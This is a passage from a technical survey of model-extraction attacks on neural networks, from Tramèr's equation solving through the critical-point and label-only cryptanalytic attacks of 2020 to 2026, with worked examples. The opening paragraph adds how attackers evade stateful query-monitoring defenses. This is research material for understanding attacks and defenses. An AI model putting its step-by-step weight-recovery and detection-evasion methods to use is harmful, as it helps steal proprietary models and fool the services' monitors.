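Monitoring depends on a threshold for how similar queries must be to raise suspicion. A loose threshold also catches customers who send successive video frames or several photographs of the same scene, while a strict one lets attackers avoid detection by spacing their queries further apart and accepting less accurate estimates. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacks first probed what a monitoring system would reject, then adjusted their queries to stay outside that range. On several datasets,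 systems that had stopped almost all standard attacks failed against most of the adjusted ones.

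## First recoveries of weights and biases through queries, 2016 to 2020

An attacker who estimates gradients has to buy new queries for every image. Recovering the parameters also takes queries, but afterwards the attacker can compute exact gradients for any image without contacting the service again. The attacker can also use the recovered model in place of the paid service or to help reconstruct private training data.

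### Solving equations

For the simplest models, recovery is school algebra. Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It has $d$ weights $w$ and one bias $b$, and returns the score

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, which won a test-of-time award in 2026, pointed out that each answer from a logistic regression model gives a linear equation in its unknown parameters. An attacker with $d + 1$ independent equations can solve for all the parameters. Suppose a model with two inputs returns 0.731 for $(0,0)$, 0.953 for $(1,0)$ and 0.119 for $(0,1)$. The log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, are then 1, 3 and $-2$ after rounding, so the bias is 1 and the weights are $3 - 1 = 2$ and $-2 - 1 = -3$.

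This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most on the data sets tested, and the copy's scores matched the original's to within a billionth. An attack would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time.

With more than two classes, each answer gives one equation per class. These equations are no longer linear, but the attacker can solve them by training a copy on the scores, because the loss for these models can be set up to have a single minimum. Copying a model with 530 parameters took 530 queries. On Amazon's service, the researchers copied a classifier of handwritten digits, which they had trained in their own account, with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

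A hidden layer makes the problem harder, since training may end in one of many local minima. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. The parameters of such a copy may still differ from the target's.

Tramèr and colleagues also showed that recovering a model's parameters first can reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct its training data. An earlier attack on a face-recognition model needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one person's face from the training data, or about 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr's team copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

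Returning less information made the attacks harder but did not stop them. Rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the multi-class attack, while rounding to two or three weakened it. When a two-class model returned only labels, the attacker could search for points on the decision boundary and use them to work out the boundary's equation, which took about 2,050 queries instead of 41.

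### Gradients returned as explanations

Some tools explain a classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that influenced it. The simplest such explanation is the input gradient. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied what a service reveals about its model by returning this gradient. For a linear model $w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$, so it reveals every parameter except the bias $b$.

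They then considered networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons and no biases:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_i \cdot x)$$

Here $A_i$ contains the weights into neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight out of it. The gradient at $x$ is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the neurons that are on. If only one neuron switches on or off between two nearby inputs, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$ for that neuron. The algorithm searches along a random line for every place where the gradient changes, then determines the signs by solving a set of linear equations.

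Milli and colleagues' algorithm uses a number of gradient queries that grows as $h \log h$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on the number of inputs $d$. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, since the network has about that many parameters. They proved that the algorithm still works if the attacker estimates each gradient by finite differences, which takes about $d$ times as many queries.

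In their experiments, they trained a copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients, a cruder method that also works on deeper networks. A copy of a convolutional network for MNIST reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger networks on CIFAR-10, gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of about ten. Fewer queries were needed partly because each answer was larger, as a single gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers. Averaging each gradient over noisy versions of the image, a common way to make explanations look cleaner, gave practically no protection against this attack.

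*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes a later attack called MEGEX, which trains a copy of the target model from returned gradients without any real data.

### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated goals that earlier work had often mixed. A thief who wants a free product needs accuracy, so that the copy gives correct answers. Someone preparing another attack needs fidelity, so that the copy gives the same answers as the target, including its mistakes, on a specified set of inputs. Functional equivalence requires the same answers on every input. Exact recovery requires the same parameters, which queries cannot achieve.

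A trained copy can be nearly as accurate as its target. With 4,000 queries and a large supply of unlabelled images, Jagielski and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.3% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the target.

Fidelity, or how often the copy agrees with the target, is more limited. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, a copy with the same starting weights and the same order of training data as the target agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random inputs. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

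To get functional equivalence, an attacker has to calculate the parameters. No method can do this efficiently for every network. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero everywhere except in one tiny box of inputs. If the box depends on ten pixels with 256 possible values each, finding it can take about $10^{24}$ queries. Practical attacks assume that the target has no such region.

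Their own attack combined the idea of subtracting gradients with finite differences, so it needed only ordinary answers. It recovered networks with one hidden layer:

- For 12,500 parameters, it took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 MNIST test images.
- For 100,000 parameters, it took about 1.2 million queries, and the labels differed on two images.

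About one gradient measurement in 10,000 went wrong. A single wrong weight does little harm, but the attacker calculates the neuron's bias from its weights, and a wrong bias shifts the neuron's sum for every input. Jagielski and colleagues repaired most of this damage by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training a correction to the biases along with a new last layer. The repaired copy of a 400,000-parameter network agreed with the target on 99.3% of test images. Adversarial examples made on the repaired copies fooled the targets every time.

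### Boundaries that bend

In a network with several hidden layers, the attacker also has to find out which layer each neuron belongs to. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that this can be inferred from the shape of each neuron's boundary, the set of inputs at which the neuron switches on or off. The boundary of a first-layer neuron is a flat surface, or a straight line if the network takes only two numbers as input. The boundary of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

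For example, a second-layer neuron that computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 2$ switches where this expression equals zero. For positive $x_2$, that boundary is the line $x_2 = 2$ when $x_1$ is negative and the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ when $x_1$ is positive. The boundary bends at $x_1 = 0$, where the first-layer neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ switches, and the size of the bend reveals the weight of 2 between the two neurons.

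Rolnick and Körding proved that, with rare exceptions, these boundaries determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and all the hidden weights and biases up to reordering and rescaling. The proof requires that the boundaries of each pair of connected neurons meet somewhere. If they never meet, the weight between the two neurons may be impossible to determine. For example, if the later neuron is off whenever the earlier one is on, a small change in that weight does not affect any output.

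The experiments recovered less than the theorem allows. They recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, but the second layer only in two-layer networks whose first layer had ten neurons.

### The critical-point attack

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned these ideas into an attack that recovered whole networks with up to three hidden layers. They compared the problem to breaking a cipher by choosing messages, seeing their encrypted versions and working out the secret key. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to resist such attacks.

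The attack recovers one layer at a time:

1. **Find a critical point.** This is an input at which one neuron is exactly between off and on. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and compares the output's slope at two points on it. If the slopes differ, some neuron switches in between.
2. **Measure the gradient on both sides** of the critical point by finite differences.
3. **Subtract.** Close to the critical point every other neuron stays on or stays off, so its contribution is the same on both sides and cancels. What remains is the weight vector of the neuron that switched, multiplied by an unknown number. This is the neuron's signature.
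4. **Calculate the bias.** The neuron's sum is zero at the critical point $x^*$, so $b = -w \cdot x^*$.
5. **Settle the sign.** The signature could be the weight vector or its negative.
6. **Remove the layer.** Once all its neurons are known, the attacker can calculate the layer's outputs for any input and treat the rest of the network as a new, smaller target.

The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker finds it by solving linear equations.

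### An example with two neurons

Suppose the target is

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2 + 1) + \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

and the attacker can only query it. Along the line $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1 at $x_1 = 0$, with a slope of 1, and 8 at $x_1 = 3$, with a slope of 3. The slopes differ, so a neuron switches in between. If there is only one, the output follows $1 + x_1$ up to that point and $3x_1 - 1$ after it. These two lines meet at $x_1 = 1$, where both equal 2. The attacker queries $(1,1)$, gets 2, and has found a critical point. Any other answer would have meant that more than one neuron switches in the interval, and the attacker would have divided it and tried again.

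The gradient is $(3,-3)$ on one side of the critical point and $(1,1)$ on the other. Their difference, $(2,-4)$, gives the first neuron's signature, the direction $(1,-2)$. The neuron's sum must be zero at the critical point $(1,1)$, so $1 - 2 + b = 0$ and the bias is 1.

In practice, Carlini and colleagues step forwards and backwards along one input at a time, which allows larger steps but loses some signs. With a step of 0.1 the answers are:

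| Direction | Output after a step forwards | Output after a step backwards | Slope ahead | Slope behind | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1 | $-3$ | 4 |
| Both together | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows show that the second weight is twice the first in magnitude, but not whether they have the same sign. If they did, moving both inputs together would change the slope by $2 + 4 = 6$. The change is only 2, so the signs are opposite and the direction is again $(1,-2)$.

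This still leaves two candidates, $\max(0,\, x_1 - 2x_2 + 1)$ and $\max(0,\, -x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$. An attacker cannot tell them apart from measurements around the critical point, because $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$ differ by $z$. The slope of $z$ is the same everywhere, so it cancels in the subtraction.

To decide, the attacker first finds the second neuron's signature, $(1,1)$ with bias 0, in the same way. Moving from the critical point $(1,1)$ to $(4/3, 2/3)$ raises $x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ from 0 to 1, and moving to $(2/3, 4/3)$ lowers it to $-1$. Both moves leave $x_1 + x_2$ unchanged. The output is 2 at the critical point, 4 after the first move and 2 after the second. Only the first move changes the output, so the neuron is on when $x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ is positive, and the first candidate is right. The same kind of test shows when the second neuron is on.

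Only the last layer is left to recover. If the outgoing weights are $a$ and $c$ and the output bias is $e$, the outputs at $(1,1)$, $(4/3,2/3)$ and $(0,0)$ give $2c + e = 2$, $a + 2c + e = 4$ and $a + e = 2$. The solution is $a = 2$, $c = 1$ and $e = 0$.

### Deeper layers

A random line through the input space of a deeper network crosses critical points from every layer, and a single query's answer doesn't show which layer a point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues compute a direction, called a signature, at each point and look for repeats. Critical points of the same first-layer neuron share a direction, while those of a deeper neuron usually have different directions because its boundary bends. Directions that appear more than once therefore belong to the first layer.

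Recovering the second layer is harder because the attacker can't change its inputs one at a time. Instead, the attacker makes small random changes to the network's input, uses the recovered first layer to calculate how they change that layer's outputs, and solves linear equations for the second layer's weights.

At any critical point, about half of the first-layer neurons are off, and the weights that lead from them have no effect there. The attack recovers these missing weights by combining several critical points of the same neuron. If one point gives the weights $(1, 3, 2, ?)$ and another gives $(2, ?, 4, 8)$, the entries known in both differ by a factor of two, so the full vector is $(1, 3, 2, 4)$ up to scale.

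### The cost of settling signs

The sign test in the example needs an input that changes one neuron's sum without changing the others. Such inputs usually exist if no layer is wider than the one before it. But most networks of practical interest have at least one wider layer, and the attack has to try every combination of signs for that layer.

To check a guess of the signs, the attacker collects many critical points of one neuron in the next layer by following its boundary through the bends. That neuron's sum is zero at each of these points, so if the guess is correct, the current layer's outputs there all satisfy a single linear equation. Otherwise, such an equation almost certainly doesn't exist.

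Checking more guesses for the signs takes no further queries, but the computation doubles with each added neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million sign combinations, and one of 128 has about $3 \times 10^{38}$, far too many to try. From 2023 onwards, researchers found much faster ways to determine the signs.

### Why a rough gradient is not enough

An attacker can use gradients estimated from 50 random directions to build an adversarial example in many small steps. The same estimate would be almost all noise if used as a weight vector, and a neuron rebuilt from it would switch at the wrong inputs. If the inputs are 784-pixel images of digits, the attacker therefore has to measure all 784 directions for every neuron, so the number of queries grows with the number of parameters.

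Errors also grow from layer to layer, because the attacker calculates each layer's inputs from the layers already recovered. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover.

They solved this by refining each layer's weights before moving on to the next. The attack uses the rough weights to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, searches near each prediction for the true one, and recalculates the weights from the corrected points. This reduced the relative error in the weights from about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-11}$ or less.

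ReLU networks are linear between critical points, so rounding is the only source of error in these measurements. If the outputs are near 1 and the attacker takes steps of a millionth, rounding changes the measured slope by about $10^{-10}$ with 64-bit answers, by about 0.1 with 32-bit answers, and by up to 100 if the service rounds to four decimals. The equation-solving attack on simpler models still worked with answers rounded to four decimals because its queries can be far apart, which avoids dividing by a tiny step.

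### Queries and errors

Carlini and colleagues compared their attack with the two earlier ones. In the table, 784-32-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output. The error is an upper limit on how far the copy's output differs from the target's over the whole range of inputs tested.

| Network | Parameters | Earlier attack | Queries | Error | Critical-point attack: queries | Error |
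|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 300,000 | 23 | 600,000 | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 34 | 3.0 million | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 0.09 | 66,000 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Rolnick and Körding | 34 million | Failed ten times | 140,000 | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
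| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | | | | 230,000 | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | | | | 370,000 | $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

The large errors in the first two rows are consistent with the near-perfect agreement that Jagielski and colleagues reported. They counted matching labels on ordinary digits, while this table covers inputs that look nothing like digits, where one bad weight or bias can change the output a great deal. On networks with one hidden layer, the new attack needed 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as theirs but was far more precise. The attack on the 100,480-parameter network took less than an hour.

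### What the attack could not do in 2020

The networks were small. The largest with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 parameters, while the largest image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues imitated by training had 193 million.

The attack also required more access than attackers usually have, because the attacker had to know the architecture, send arbitrary numbers as inputs and receive the raw output in 64-bit precision. Carlini and colleagues wrote that adding noise, returning only labels or detecting the attack would each easily defeat it. They thought the only fundamental requirement was that the network use ReLU or a similar function made of straight pieces, because a smooth activation function has no critical points to find.

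Those conditions can still hold when an owner relies on cryptography to keep a model secret. In secure inference, a customer and a provider compute an answer together without the customer seeing the weights or the provider seeing the input. The cryptography protects the computation but does not limit what the answers reveal, and the attack uses only the answers.

Researchers were still working on the other assumptions in September 2026. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with convolutional networks whose design the attacker does not know. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses several outputs at once to find signatures, whereas the 2020 attack used only one.

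## Recovering deeper networks, and networks that return only labels, 2023 to 2026

The critical-point attack of 2020 found each neuron's signature, its weight vector up to an unknown factor, but often had to try every combination of signs. It recovered at most three hidden layers and needed raw outputs in 64-bit precision. Later attacks removed the search over signs, reached eight hidden layers, and recovered small trained networks from their labels alone. The networks recovered in full were still tiny, and recovery from labels took billions of queries.

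### Finding signs without trying every combination

In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues published two methods for finding signs in polynomial time, so the computation grows as a power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues combined the two methods in *Navigating the Deep* (2025).

The first method solves a system of equations. Near an input $x$ the network is linear. An attacker who knows a layer's signatures can calculate how a small change to the input moves each neuron's sum, up to sign. If $y_k$ lists these movements for the $k$-th change and $z_k$ is the resulting change in the output, then

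$$c \cdot y_k = z_k$$

where $c$ has one entry per neuron, its effect on the output. A neuron that is off has no effect, so its entry is zero. The solution therefore shows which neurons are off at $x$. Since the signature shows on which side of the neuron's boundary $x$ lies, this settles the sign. The method needs as many independent movements as there are neurons. If only 130 neurons in an earlier layer are on, the 256 sums of a later layer cannot move in 256 independent ways, so the method usually works only for the first layer.

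The second method, the neuron wiggle, tests one neuron at a time. The attacker starts at one of the neuron's critical points and moves the input in the direction that changes that neuron's sum the most, changing it by $\varepsilon$. In a layer of $d$ neurons, the other sums typically change by about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ each, which adds up to a change of length about $\varepsilon$. On the side of the critical point where the target neuron is on, its own change raises the total to about $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. On the other side, ReLU blocks that change, so the total stays at about $\varepsilon$. The network's output should therefore change about 1.4 times as much on the "on" side. The later layers blur this difference, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points and takes a majority vote.

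Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, and got all but ten signs right. But they gave their algorithm the correct signatures, assuming that the 2020 method could supply them.

Foerster and colleagues checked that assumption in the same year by running both stages together, and found that recovering signatures was the bottleneck. After more than 36 hours of computing, they had not recovered the fourth layer of a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. The wiggle also did worse on small networks, where the vote on many neurons' signs stayed close however many critical points they added. One wrong sign typically ruins the recovery of the next layer, so they recommended trying all combinations of signs for the doubtful neurons, which brings back the exponential search.

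Liu and colleagues avoided that search by using the wiggle only where its result was clear. Every neuron known to be off at $x$ removes one unknown from the system of equations. They removed the neurons most confidently identified as off until the system had a unique solution, which gave the remaining signs. They also added equations from neighbouring regions in which only neurons of earlier layers had switched. On a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the wiggle alone found 44 of the 56 signs in layers 2 to 8, and the combination found all 56. On the 1.2-million-parameter network, the wiggle made 15 errors and the combination made none. In both tests the attacker again had the correct weights of all earlier layers.

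### Two failures in deeper layers

Liu and colleagues also explained why signature recovery had stalled after the third layer.

The first failure comes from a shortage of equations. Suppose three neurons are active in the second layer but only two in the first. The three outputs of the second layer can then change in at most two independent ways, so a critical point in the third layer gives two equations for three weights. The 2020 attack returns one of the many solutions, usually a wrong one. The problem gets worse with depth, because one earlier layer with too few active neurons is enough to cause it. If each earlier layer has a 70% chance of having enough active neurons, all five layers before the sixth have enough only 17% of the time. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique solution.

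Liu and colleagues kept the whole set of solutions for each critical point and looked for vectors common to two sets, allowing for an unknown factor between them, because two points from the same neuron must share the true signature. To rule out chance matches, they accepted a match only when there were more equations than unknowns. This made at least 90% of the fourth layer's critical points usable.

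The second failure comes from neurons in layers the attacker has not reached yet. The 2020 attack assumed that every repeated signature belonged to the current layer. But suppose the attacker is working on layer 4 and finds two critical points of a neuron in layer 6. If the same neurons in layers 4 and 5 are on at both points, those two layers together compute the same linear function at both. The neuron in layer 6 then produces a repeated signature, just as a neuron in layer 4 would.

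To detect these deeper neurons, the attacker calculates about 100 places that a neuron's boundary should pass through if the neuron belongs to the current layer, and queries the target there. If the boundary is missing from even one of them, it has bent at a neuron that the attacker doesn't know, so it must belong to a deeper layer. This test misses some deeper neurons, so Liu and colleagues also discarded small groups of matching points and groups that matched many points already identified as deeper. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and wide networks need them less because two points rarely share the same pattern of active neurons. In the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, only three of 189 groups came from deeper layers.

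With these repairs, Liu and colleagues used only queries to recover whole networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The copies' outputs were within 0.036% of the originals' on 73% of the input space. Outputs on the rest of the space depend on weights that the attack did not find. A weight between two neurons affects the output only when both are active, and some pairs are active together only on inputs that the attack never reached.

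### Intersection points

All these attacks use the network's raw output. If a service returns only a label, the attacker can't detect a critical point, because the label is normally the same on both sides of it. The attacker can find only points on the decision boundary, and each one shows only that two classes are tied there.

In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues made the first attempt to recover weights from labels alone. Their attack used a polynomial number of queries but still tried every combination of signs. It worked only on two-class classifiers, and the largest networks they targeted had four hidden neurons.

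A few weeks later, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a way around the search. Since a ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches, its decision boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches. An input at such a bend lies on the decision boundary and on a neuron's on-off boundary at once. Carlini and colleagues called it a dual point, and later papers call it an intersection point. The attacker finds one as follows:

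1. Take two inputs with different labels and search the line between them for the point where the label changes.
2. Find a second boundary point close to the first. The line through both runs along the boundary.
3. Follow this line until it leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there, so this is an intersection point.
4. Measure which way the boundary faces on each side of the bend. To do this, step off the boundary along one input, then search along another input for the distance that leads back to it. The ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of two entries of the normal, the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Repeat for every input.

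The two normals differ by a multiple of the neuron's signature. An attacker with logits could recover the signature by subtracting one gradient from the other. With only labels, the attacker learns the direction of each normal but not its length, so subtraction does not work. The attacker knows only that the signature is some combination of the two normals, and needs a second intersection point of the same neuron to determine which combination.

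For example, a first-layer neuron might have weights $(1, 2, 0)$. At one intersection point the normals are $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,2,1)$. At another, where different neurons are on, they are $(1,0,1)$ and $(2,2,1)$. Each pair spans a plane, and both planes contain $(1,2,0)$ because $(1,2,1) - (0,0,1) = (2,2,1) - (1,0,1) = (1,2,0)$. The planes share no other direction, so this is the neuron's signature. Changing the length of any of the four normals would not change the planes.

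With more than three inputs, two such planes from different first-layer neurons almost never share a direction. A shared direction is therefore a sign that both points belong to the same neuron, and the attacker uses it to sort the points into groups. This does not work with only three inputs, where any two such planes share a direction. For deeper layers, the attacker first maps the points and their planes through the layers already recovered. Many neurons are off at any one point, so the attacker then needs several points to complete each signature.

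### Signs from distances, and what the experiment used

Carlini and colleagues adapted the neuron wiggle to determine the signs. From an intersection point, the attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer makes it bend. The next bend usually comes sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, because the neuron adds to the changes in later layers. The attacker already knows the weights of earlier neurons, and so can recognise and ignore the bends they cause.

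Each walk gives one vote on a neuron's sign. In the third layer of the test network, the later neurons changed faster on the "on" side at 82% of the points on average, but at only 59% for the most difficult neuron. If 55% of the votes are right, an attacker needs about 1,000 of them to be 99% sure of the sign.

The test network had 935,370 parameters, with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a fourth of 64, and classified CIFAR-10 images with 52% accuracy. Trying every combination of signs in one of the wide layers would take $2^{256}$ steps. Carlini and colleagues reported recovering the whole network, with most signatures accurate to at least 18 binary digits and every sign correct. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a machine with 256 processor cores, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours.

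But this was not an attack through labels alone. Carlini and colleagues state that they

- calculated the normals from the network's weights instead of measuring them with queries,
- left out the time needed to group the points by neuron, because comparing a million points in pairs would have taken weeks,
- gave the attack perfect copies of all earlier layers at each stage, and
- started the sign tests from intersection points and normals that they already had.

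The experiment shows that each step can work on a network of this size, but not that errors stay under control when the steps are run in sequence. The fourth layer may also have been unusually easy to recover. Liu and colleagues point out that it is much narrower than the layer before it, which prevents the problems they found in deep networks.

A later version of the paper adds a demonstration that runs all the way from queries to a finished copy. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* why it proves less than it seems to. The target is an untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its designers chose weight vectors at right angles to one another and set the biases so that each neuron is on about half the time, a structure that trained networks do not have. This structure makes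 it fairly easy to find intersection points at which every earlier neuron is on. From such a point, walking on the "off" side never reaches a bend caused by a later neuron before an earlier neuron switches, so a single walk can settle the sign.

### Neurons that never switch off

To recover a neuron, the attacker needs inputs at which it switches between off and on. Carlini and colleagues assumed that a polynomial number of queries would find enough of these inputs for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo challenged this assumption in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons each on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, and measured how often each neuron was on for random inputs.

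If a neuron is on with probability $p$, two random inputs fall on opposite sides of its boundary with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time. For one that is off once in a million inputs, it is 0.000002, so its intersection points should be about 250,000 times as rare. A search for a million intersection points confirmed that the number found for each neuron was proportional to this probability. Ito and colleagues then found that the chance of switching for the neuron that switched least in each layer fell exponentially with depth, in which case the number of queries grows exponentially too.

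An attacker can leave out a neuron that is practically always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. A persistent neuron, which is practically always on, affects every answer, and if the attacker leaves it out, the equations for the next layer no longer have an exact solution. Ito and colleagues left out a single persistent neuron in layer 9 and tried to recover layer 10. The recovered signatures pointed in slightly wrong directions, and beyond a certain number of intersection points, adding more hardly reduced the error. Doubling the network's width cut the error by roughly half or slightly more, but an attacker can't choose the width.

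This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who see no need to identify persistent neurons individually. They argue that such a neuron acts as a fixed linear function, which the attacker accounts for when recovering the last layer. That is true for the output if the attacker reaches the last layer, but the error that Ito and colleagues measured appears before that point. They expect attackers with access to logits to face the same problem, but did not test this.

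Their evidence comes from random Gaussian inputs to two kinds of trained network, so it does not establish that every label-only attack must take exponential time. A search aimed at a particular neuron might find its boundary sooner. But if a neuron never switches, no number of queries would help the original attack.

### Reading a persistent neuron through the next layer

Ito and colleagues' solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that ReLU doesn't change the output of a neuron that is always on. Such a neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights show up directly in the boundaries of neurons in the next layer.

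Suppose that the first layer has an ordinary neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which the attacker has already recovered, and a persistent one that computes $x_1 + x_2 + 10$ and stays positive for all the inputs in use. A second-layer neuron computes

$$2h - (x_1 + x_2 + 10) + 12 = 2h - x_1 - x_2 + 2$$

and switches where this is zero. Three inputs on its boundary are $(1,3)$, $(2,4)$ and $(-1,3)$. The attacker can calculate $h$ for each and write the points as $(h, x_1, x_2)$, which gives $(1,1,3)$, $(2,2,4)$ and $(0,-1,3)$. In these coordinates the boundary is flat, and the only direction perpendicular to it is $(2,-1,-1)$. The first entry is the weight from $h$. The other two are the persistent neuron's weights $(1,1)$ multiplied by its outgoing weight of $-1$.

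The 10 has merged with the second neuron's bias, so the attacker does not learn it and does not need it. The copy leaves out the persistent neuron's ReLU, and the next layer absorbs the constant and the sign. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker sees only mixtures of their weights. Repeating the procedure with at least as many next-layer neurons as persistent ones gives enough mixtures to compute the same outputs, though the individual weight vectors remain unknown.

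Grouping the intersection points is harder here because the extra coordinates depend on the others and any two points seem to match. In the tests, sets of three or four points were enough to tell true groups from false ones. Ito and colleagues applied the method to networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer. They determined the number of persistent neurons from the measurements each time, and the recovered mixtures matched the true ones to within an angle of about $10^{-8}$. The copy is correct as long as these neurons stay on. If each of the $n$ persistent and $m$ inactive neurons changes state with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the copy is correct on at least a fraction $1 - (n+m)\varepsilon$ of inputs.

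Because these tests assumed that intersection points were measured without error, Ito and colleagues called both their own attack and that of Carlini and colleagues entirely theoretical.

### Signs from angles

Following the decision boundary with queries is difficult. The measured normals are slightly wrong, so the attacker may drift off the boundary and mistake the drift for a bend. Long steps can miss a bend, but short steps take more queries. The attacker also has to measure a new normal after every bend caused by an earlier neuron. In 2026, Ito and colleagues replaced these walks along the boundary with a calculation that needs no queries.

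The idea is that only the normal on the "on" side contains the target neuron's weights. The earlier example with signature $(1,2,0)$ shows the effect:

| Intersection point | Cosine with the "off" normal | Cosine with the "on" normal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.91 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.89 |

A cosine can also be negative, because the neuron may raise or lower the score and the signature's sign is not yet known. The attacker therefore compares squared cosines and takes the side with the larger values as the "on" side.

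In a wide layer the difference is much smaller, because dozens of other neurons also contribute to the normal. Ito and colleagues estimate that, in a layer of width $d$ with half its neurons on, the cosines scatter around zero with a variance of $2/d$ on the "off" side and $6/d$ on the "on" side. At width 128, their typical sizes are 0.13 and 0.22. A single point is weak evidence, but averaging over about 45 points should separate the two sides by three standard errors at any width.

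The plain cosine worked in the second layer of an untrained network and failed on trained and deeper ones. There are two reasons, and Ito and colleagues correct for both:

- The earlier layers stretch some directions and shrink others. The attack undoes this by translating each normal back into the inputs of the target layer.
- Training makes many neurons point in similar directions, so even the "off" normal can resemble the target's signature. The attack rescales the space to give less weight to directions that many of the layer's other signatures share.

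The attacker can also use an exact test, which sometimes needs only one intersection point. Only the "off" normal is a combination of the other active neurons' signatures. In a first layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, the 127 other signatures span only a small part of the space, so the attacker can check which normal lies in that part. In later layers, the test becomes possible once the attacker knows enough signs to exclude the inactive neurons.

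Ito and colleagues compared the cosine method with the walks on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Both methods used the same 50 intersection points for each neuron:

| Layer | Neurons tested | Correct signs, cosine method | Correct signs, walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |
| All | 510 | 506 | 337 |

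All four of the cosine method's errors were low-confidence results, and the exact test corrected them. The walks did poorly partly because 50 points are too few for them; Carlini and colleagues had used 100 to 1,000. As in the earlier experiments, the attacker started with exact signatures, points and earlier layers, so the table compares only the two ways of finding signs.

### A trained network recovered from labels alone

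Ito and colleagues then ran the whole attack using only queries. Their targets were four networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, each with 784 inputs, ten classes, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and about 14,000 parameters. The attacker knew the architecture and saw only labels.

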